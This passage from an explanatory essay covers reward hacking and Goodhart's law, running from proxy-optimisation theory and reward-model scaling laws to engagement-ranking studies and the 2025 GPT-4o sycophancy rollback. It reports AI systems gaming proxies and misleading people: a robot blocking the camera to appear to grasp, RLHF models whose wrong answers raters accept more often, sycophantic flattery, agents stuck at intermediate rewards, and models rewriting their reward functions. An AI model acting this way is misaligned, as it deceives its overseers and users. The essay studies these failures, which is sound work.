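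Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is now above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. If the household starts with 5 units of nutrition, the condition holds, because the household starts at a value of 3.24 and the best it can do without nutrition is 3.16. If it starts with 4 units, the condition fails. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state keeps some missing feature above its minimum. This holds from both starting points, because the best state always has 5 units each of calm and nutrition. Pursuing calm to the end therefore always misses the best outcome, even when it improves on the start.

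These conditions fit the examples better than compactness does. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it should explain. Full optimisation drives the missing features to their minimum, and the condition is, in effect, that this would be worse than today. Whether it would be depends on the proxy. The answer is obvious for a child's nutrition, but it isn't obvious for many of the measures governments and companies use.

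Neth concludes that anyone who wants to maximise what is valuable faces a dilemma, because the true objective is usually too complicated to write down and a simpler substitute will eventually fail. Neth applies this to cost-benefit analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good.

An obvious reply is that imperfect proxies often serve people well, and Neth grants a good deal of it. The results describe only where optimisation ends, and they don't establish how soon the harm begins. In the effort example the child is better off than at the start for nearly the whole journey. Neth also offers a way to decide whether a better measure is worth paying for. Maximising calm instead of the true objective costs the household 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. If learning about the child's nutrition would cost more than that, the parent does better to maximise calm than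 to pay for the information. (Starting from 5 units of nutrition, doing nothing would be better than maximising calm, by 0.07.)

The count of chronic illnesses that replaced predicted cost in the hospital programme was also a proxy, and it worked much better. Neth argues strongly against maximising one fixed proxy without limit, but the argument is much weaker against using proxies at all.

### Hackable in principle and hacked in practice

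Another line of theory concerns which proxies are safe no matter how a system optimises them. The earlier definition of a hackable proxy comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). A pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with *J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′), where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the average total rewards under the two functions. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

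A proxy can leave out something the user wants without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic and bedroom, it is unhackable, because a set of rooms that earns more is never worse for the owner than one that earns less. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

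That example works because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Most learning systems choose actions with probabilities, and then almost no proxy is unhackable. Suppose dinner is worth 10 to the child, a story 6 and a sweet 0, and the parent repairs the household's rule so that it ranks them correctly, giving them 10, 2 and 0 points. A policy that tosses a coin between dinner and a sweet averages 5 by either measure. Always telling a story is worth 6 to the child but earns only 2 points, so the coin toss scores higher even though the story is better for the child. To rule this out, the points would have to match the spacing of the true values as well as their order.

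Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each situation, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Their abstract mentions only the second possibility, presumably because rewards with identical rankings are the same for practical purposes. The result also holds over only the policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

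However, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. If the household system must always respond in the same way, one such proxy gives 10 points for dinner and none for a story or a sweet. It scores the story and the sweet equally, so it never reverses their order.

The theorem establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists somewhere, not that systems will exploit every proxy. It therefore doesn't support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a compressed version of what people want. The definition is also symmetrical, so a proxy counts as hackable if it gives a low score to some policy that would be excellent by the true standard. A robot learning to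 wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, as Skalse and colleagues remark, so its reward doesn't need to account for that possibility.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" states that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and cites experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. It still concludes that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized". Its theorem does not prove this, because whether optimising a particular proxy is safe depends on how the system searches and when it stops, and the theorem covers neither.

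### Four ways for calm to stop tracking health

The theorems show that a proxy can fail, but they give little idea of what to look for. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can lose its connection with a goal.

Regressional Goodhart happens because choosing the option with the best score also selects for luck. A parent tries thirty bedtime routines for one evening each and keeps the one that produced the least crying. That routine is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky evening, perhaps because the child had been swimming. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, the parent should expect a fraction Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(luck)) of the winner's apparent advantage to last, which is half when the two variances are equal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by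 height alone. Any imperfect measure has this problem, but when quality and luck are normally distributed, it only makes the gains smaller than they looked, and the winning routine is still the one most likely to be best.

In the extremal kind, selection pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone has observed it. Suppose the child usually cries for 20 to 60 minutes a day, and less on days when it has eaten well. If it doesn't cry at all one day, it may have a fever. In that case, the relationship between crying and eating has changed outside the usual range. Sometimes the relationship stays the same but the parent has oversimplified it. If each extra ten minutes of nap has brought a calmer afternoon, the parent may extrapolate and allow a five-hour nap, after which the child sleeps badly at night.

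Causal Goodhart happens when somebody changes the measure without advancing the goal. A good meal calms the child, but a parent can also use a sweet to calm the child without providing a meal. Putting a cushion over the microphone is a purer case, since it changes only the reading. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe interventions on a shared cause. A regular routine might make the child both calmer and hungrier at mealtimes, which is why calm used to indicate good eating. Once the parent has made the routine as regular as possible, the remaining differences between calm and restless evenings have other causes, so they are a poor guide to how well the child ate. The routine still helped the child, but further effort to increase calm may not.

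The adversarial kind involves someone else with their own goals. The child may learn that crying brings sweets and cry to get them, which makes crying a poorer sign of hunger. The nursing homes that recorded false schizophrenia diagnoses to protect their ratings are another example. So is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, if the parent rewarded the household system for each cry it soothed, the system could earn more reward by waking the child.

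The mechanisms often occur together, and the classification depends partly on whom one counts as an actor. The sweets are a causal failure if the parent alone is acting, through a device, and also a cobra effect if the household system is a separate agent responding to an incentive. The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to do next. Repeating each bedtime routine on several evenings would reduce the role of luck, but it would never reveal that the sweets were replacing dinner.

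### The rise and fall in language models

Chatbot developers often train a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a system can optimise for these scores before its answers get worse. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the proxy, here the reward model's score, past that point.

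Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. They treated its score, called the gold score, as the truth. To create proxies, they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled using the gold score. They then optimised against each proxy either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

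To track the amount of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The household system began with a probability of one quarter for each response. When it gives sweets seven times in ten and each other response one time in ten, its divergence is 0.45, and when it gives nothing but sweets it is 1.39. Gao and colleagues worked with the square root of the divergence, *d*, and found that the gain in gold score followed one of two formulas:

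- for best-of-*n* sampling, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and turns down more gently. The researchers fitted these formulas to the data and didn't derive them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

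Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the answers could improve for longer before getting worse. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length even when answers are far too long.

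The gold score is itself a model's output, so the curves don't measure any gap between that score and what people want. The researchers also assumed that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Language models have since rewritten their own reward functions in experiments, so there is more reason to take that warning seriously now than in 2022.

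### When rare errors dominate

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early did. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely, depending on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

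The proxy reward can be treated as the true value plus an error. If the error is *light-tailed*, as in a normal distribution, huge errors are so rare that a policy has to change a great deal to produce them regularly. If it is *heavy-tailed*, huge errors are still uncommon, but much less so. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*², so that one answer in a trillion gets a score at least a million too high. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015. It behaves almost exactly as before and is no more useful, but its score is excellent. By producing even larger and rarer errors, it could raise its average score by any amount with even less divergence. With normally distributed errors, the same gain in average score requires more divergence as the errors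 get larger.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a proxy reward are heavy-tailed, there are always policies that score arbitrarily high on the proxy with almost no divergence from the original policy and no real improvement. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence makes the true value grow without limit. So even extreme optimisation of a misspecified reward doesn't have to end badly.

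They then examined two publicly available reward models, using tens of thousands of random or generated texts, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. Using the best one they found for 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 while adding 13 units of divergence. These results are reassuring about those two models, both small by current standards, but future rewards may come from other sources with heavier tails.

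The assumption of independence is a bigger weakness. In the household, the error is largest when the child misses dinner, because the points then most exaggerate how well things are going. No half hour earns more than 30 points, so the points can't have a heavy tail, yet the sweets still do harm.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one. It finds only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to cases where error and goal are not independent, as in the household.

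### How well the curves have held up

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If people or a gold model have compared *M* pairs of answers, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). The log *M* limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, so the data can't support anything better than picking the best of those. The expected best of many random draws grows very slowly with their number.

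Aouad and colleagues tested this formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). For their smallest proxy, √log *M* accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log *M* did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, though the square root was clearly better for larger proxies trained on clean labels. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log *M* by only 40 percent, so a developer who wants to optimise harder needs far more data. Without it, more optimisation is wasted or harmful. The formula doesn't describe how the gold score falls after the peak, and they haven't yet tested it with human judges or by training a policy.

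Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. The reward came from language models that read two stories and chose the better one. A larger model, trained on Reddit votes, served as the gold judge and agreed with the votes on 79 percent of pairs it hadn't seen. When the reward came from one judge that reasoned before answering, the gold judge's rating of the policy rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the comparison. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had no training on story preferences, had reached 542.

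The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 therefore still occurs with newer models and a different kind of reward. But their tentative idea that two reward models with equal test scores would hold up equally well under optimisation looks doubtful. In Raychev and colleagues' tests, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once, yet the judges that answered at once produced the better-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers also trained the two types differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the judges' accuracy was measured on stories written by people, and the policies' stories soon became different from those.

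## Why do choices and ratings teach a system the wrong goal?

More data might improve a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar stories. But even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly could teach a system the wrong goal, because choices are an imperfect guide to what people want. People choose some things only as a means to something else and others on impulse, and they often choose before they can see the results.

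### How a system learns a reward from choices

*Reward learning* means estimating a reward function from people's choices, ratings or demonstrations instead of writing it by hand. Suppose the parent disconnects the microphone, watches recordings of the child's evenings two at a time, and picks the better one from each pair. The parent prefers an evening with a story to one with a sweet 8 times in 10, and an evening with dinner to one with a story 6 times in 10.

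The usual method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues applied to games and simulated robots in a widely copied 2017 paper, assumes that each recording has a total reward *R*. The parent picks recording A over recording B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

Under this logistic formula, equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A difference of 1 gives 73 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent.

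A program then searches for the rewards that make the parent's actual choices as likely as possible. For each comparison, it takes the predicted probability of the choice the parent made and counts minus its logarithm as an error. A choice with a predicted probability of 80 percent adds 0.22 to the total, and one with 20 percent adds 1.61. The total is lowest when a story is worth ln 4, or 1.39, more than a sweet, and dinner is worth ln 1.5, or 0.41, more than a story. If a sweet scores 0, dinner scores 1.79. The formula then predicts that the parent would choose dinner over a sweet 6 times in 7, although the parent never compared them. (The zero point is arbitrary, because only differences affect the predictions.)

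Real reward models are neural networks, which can also score recordings that nobody has judged. In the last step, the household system trains on these scores just as it trained on the microphone's points. With this parent, it learns to start dinner, which fixes the original fault without anyone writing down what makes a good evening.

The formula allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the gap between the options grows. If a tired parent picks sweets over dinner 19 times in 20, the program gives sweets a reward 2.9 points higher, as it would if sweets were much better for the child. More comparisons like this only make the estimate more precise.

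### When a means looks like an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that observes Alice choosing vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but eats them for health. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them only for health.

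The parent's choices can be just as ambiguous. Shown two short recordings, the parent may choose the one where the child is sitting at the table, because a child at the table usually goes on to eat. A reward model trained on such choices may give points for every minute at the table. The system could then earn more points by keeping the child there with an empty plate than by serving dinner, since a child who has eaten leaves to play.

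Marklund and colleagues reduce the problem to three states. An agent starts in a common state, where its reward is 0 and attempts to leave rarely succeed, say 1 percent of the time. When it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state, where its reward is −1 per step. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, say 20, and returns it to the common state. The proxy reward matches the true reward except in the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1.

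| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep heading for the terminal goal | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stay at the intermediate state | 1 | −1 |

A full trip to the goal and back takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. The intended policy therefore averages 21/102 per step in proxy reward and 19/102 in true reward. Staying at the intermediate state earns nearly five times as much proxy reward, but the lowest possible average true reward. The goal's proxy reward is twenty times the intermediate state's, but the agent can be at the goal only about once in a hundred steps.

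The agent does better by staying only if it looks well ahead. An agent that discounts future rewards by 10 percent per step would still move on, because the reward of 20 is one step away. At a discount of 1 percent, it would stay.

People's choices tend to give credit to the intermediate state because people look ahead too. In the model, the *value* of a state is the total reward that follows from it under the best policy, measured against the long-run average. With the numbers above, the value of the intermediate state is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 19.8 higher. The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal, although being there subtracts 1 from the total reward, because the hard part of reaching the goal is over.

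Suppose people compare two single steps from the same starting state, and choose according to the reward so far plus the value of the state where the recording stops. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the choice depends only on value. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons link all the states, fitting the logistic formula to unlimited such data produces a reward function identical to the value function, apart from a constant. In the three-state example, an agent that maximises this learned reward stays at the intermediate state forever. With a 1 percent chance of leaving the common state, a terminal reward above about 1.01 is enough for this to happen.

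Another of their theorems covers proxies that mix the true reward with value. An agent that maximises such a proxy will average −1, however small the share of value, if the terminal reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. For example, a 7 percent share is enough to cause this when the terminal reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 percent.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem applies only to the three-state example, and that real reward models are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their account of human choice also makes the generous assumption that people know the value of each state. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely reach the real goal but can easily stay at an unrewarding stage on the way.

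Looking ahead does no harm if people score actions instead of states. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a reward function can score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available without changing which policy is best. In the three-state example, staying at the intermediate state would then score −1.19 per step and moving on would score 0. But in Knox and colleagues' experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated such scores.

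Some evidence of the problem comes from video games. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key, the learned reward was high for climbing, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues take as a sign that the learned reward also went up when the agent almost caught the suspect.

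Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may repeatedly wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists often expose a patient to the thought that triggers the habit and ask the patient to hold off, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. If developers train a reward model on choices between transcripts of professional therapy, it will probably give a high score when a patient holds off for a minute, since recovery starts that way. Once a patient is cured and leaves, the system receives no more reward from that patient. The system may therefore collect the most reward by having the patient hold off for one minute in every session without ever increasing the time.

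Marklund and colleagues grant that a well-meaning provider would notice this and patch it, but the system might then learn some other intermediate goal. How likely this is depends on the training. A therapist system rewarded only for its next reply would earn no extra reward by keeping a patient for another year.

### When an impulse looks like a wish

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms are like a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, because they see what people consume but not whether people are glad of it. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If it were a bowl of salad, refilling it would be fine.

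In their model, a user has an impulsive self, which reacts to each post or video as it comes, and a reflective self, which decides whether to visit the platform at all. Each item is worth *v* on average for as long as the reflective self wants to be there. It also costs *W*, the worth of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, the item makes the impulsive self go on to the next one regardless. A visit then has these averages:

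- net benefit to the user: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- number of items consumed: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The terms with *q* cover the time the user wants to spend. The terms with *p* cover the time after that, when the user gets nothing from the items and still gives up *W* for each one. If *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, the results look like this:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items consumed | Net benefit |
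| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.91 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A user who views 20 items in a session may get a benefit of 20 or no benefit, and a platform that records only session length can't tell which. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until the benefit reaches zero, and then the user stops visiting. The platform would see months of rising engagement followed by the sudden loss of a heavy user.

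Moreish content can also be higher in quality. If *v* rises from 2 towards 2.4 as *p* rises towards 1, the user does best at *p* = 0.5, with a net benefit of 11. But a platform that maximises session length will keep raising *p* past that point until the user's net benefit is zero.

The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, so the fault doesn't come from greed. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is partly a moral judgement. It also assumes that users correctly foresee how much good a visit will do them. Users who don't could keep visiting long after the visits start doing them more harm than good.

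Neuroscience offers one explanation of how people can pursue things they don't enjoy. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, assess their theory that certain dopamine systems produce "wanting", the pull towards a reward, but not "liking", the pleasure of having it. In vulnerable people, addictive drugs can strengthen the wanting for a long time without increasing the liking. Ordinarily the two go together, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* explains, so what people pursue is usually a fair guide to what they enjoy. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out a competing theory, Rolls's, in which the same specification of a reward accounts both for working to get it and for the emotion on receiving it. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on which theory is right, since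 it requires only that people sometimes act against their own considered preferences.

Researchers can check whether they do so on social media by asking them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

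Overall, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological selection. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased engagement. So engagement was a passable proxy for what people said they wanted, except in politics, where ranking by engagement selected tweets they wanted less.

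Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets, about twenty per person, by what each person said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently keep some of their hostility on reflection, so asking them what they want won't remove it. The test was limited because there were so few tweets to choose from, and half of them had been picked for engagement. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

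More recent work on the same platform, now called X, suggests how the mismatch might arise. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values that a language model detected in posts. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but slightly negatively with those the feed promoted (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so somebody who argues with a post may be shown more posts of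 the same kind.

The detailed engagement data came from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. In their replication, the mismatch held for Democrats (−0.20), but Republicans showed a very small match (0.04).

William Brady and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on Bluesky, where they could build the feeds themselves. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users had either an engagement-based feed, a chronological one, or one that limited the influence of extreme users (Northwestern University, *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026). Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed had the largest increases in moral outrage and political content, of roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. After the election, people whose feed limited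 extreme users' influence said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

A well-meant alternative can also disappoint its users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months. The alternatives promoted posts that were constructive, challenged political stereotypes or came from reliable news organisations. Hostility between supporters of different parties fell very little, by 0.027 standard deviations. People's reported experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly among those whose feeds had extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. Evidently X's normal ranking had not maximised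 the time these users spent there, and the researchers' criteria for a good post were also a proxy for what users wanted.

A much smaller study of young adults also found a gap between what people wanted to see and what they engaged with. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, gave participants a minute to scroll through a mock feed, then ten coins to spend on the kinds of posts they would like to see. The 20 people in the final sample spent more coins on high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. The researchers left out anyone without such a gap, so the study can't show how common it is. Some participants described how the gap affected them. One had liked a conspiracy theory post once and then received many similar ones.

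Platforms also ask users what they want, though engagement still dominates. At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking. They also agreed that using these predictions can bring users back more often. But people answer few surveys, while they scroll and click constantly, so platforms have far more data on engagement.

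User controls have a similar weakness. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that in tests on TikTok, skipping videos and marking them "Not Interested" both made an unwanted topic appear less often. When the test accounts started watching that topic again, some began receiving it again. This happened more often to accounts that had only skipped videos. Interviewing users about what they want may work better than giving them a button. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on such an interview 48 percent of the time and the baseline feed 29 percent of the time. Participants who set up a feed by a structured manual method showed no clear preference for it.

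### When the rater cannot see the result

Raters may know exactly what they want and still reward the wrong thing because they see only part of what happened. In 2017 OpenAI described a robot trained from human comparisons of videos to grasp an object. The raters saw only one camera view, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

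Leon Lang and colleagues developed a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their theory, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges by the average value of the possibilities.

Suppose the parent works in another room and can hear only whether the child is quiet at six o'clock. A proper meal is worth 10 and no meal is worth 0. From experience, the parent believes the child gets a meal on 80 percent of quiet evenings and 50 percent of noisy ones, and so rates quiet evenings 8 and noisy ones 5. The system can also keep calling the parent into the kitchen to look at the dinner, but the parent then loses work worth 3.

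| Response | What the parent notices | True value | Parent's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweet and no meal | Quiet | 0 | 8 |
| Dinner | Crying while the food cooks | 10 | 5 |
| Dinner with constant calls | The dinner and the interruptions | 7 | 7 |

Training on these ratings teaches the system to give sweets. If the parent removes the sweet dispenser, the system learns to provide dinner with constant calls, which is worse than plain dinner but gets a better rating. Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation*, meaning that a policy gains by making things look better than they are. They call the second *overjustification*, meaning that a policy gives up real value to make good work visible. The system doesn't need to intend to deceive, since it is only repeating what earned high ratings.

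A rating equals the true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If the policy with the highest rating isn't truly the best one, the rater must overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that a policy which maximises such ratings without being truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

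A designer who knew what the parent could hear, and what the parent inferred from it, could sometimes use the ratings to work out how much the parent values a meal. The parent rates quiet evenings 3 points higher than noisy ones and considers a meal 30 percentage points more likely on them, so a meal must be worth 3/0.3 = 10 points. But a designer who thought the difference in likelihood was 20 percentage points would get 15. And if the parent thought a meal equally likely on quiet and noisy evenings, the ratings would contain no information about the value of a meal, however many the parent gave. Lang and colleagues show that knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to identify the reward function in some cases but not in others.

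Raters who are short of time can miss a system's mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a language model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Training the model on human feedback made it no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Raters may also favour answers that agree with them, which can teach a chatbot *sycophancy*, or telling users what they like to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

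Raters often can't see the result because it hasn't happened yet. A parent who rates an evening at bedtime has seen a sweet quieten the child, but hasn't seen the toothache that comes later. If the parent foresees the toothache and marks the sweet down, the rating will be about right. But the parent may also imagine a benefit from the child sitting at an empty table, and give credit for that. Telling raters to judge only what they have seen would remove that credit, but it would also make the sweets look better. Telling them to imagine the consequences would do the reverse, and would work only if they imagined them correctly. Collecting ratings after the outcome is clear would avoid much of this guesswork, but the system would have to wait longer to learn.

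## Do chatbots, tutors and AI toys please people instead of helping them?

A chatbot's developers can learn within seconds whether a user liked an answer, but may never learn whether it helped. In April 2025 OpenAI used users' approval in a new way to train ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting version within days.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The update was to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward in training combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding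 sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how a new signal can do this while the old one stays in place. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs rating, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs rating makes up 20 percent of the reward, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. The flattering answer wins once the thumbs rating makes up more than a third of the reward, and at 40 percent it wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

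OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

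Before OpenAI released the update, its prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But such user trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

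OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second statement, it added that sycophancy tests would become part of its release process.

This is the clearest public case of a widely used chatbot getting worse after its developer added user approval to the reward. Several things changed at once, so it isn't a clean experiment, and OpenAI says only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also calls thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

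### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a chatbot is rewarded only for user approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and began another round.

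They built four settings in which bad replies could win approval.

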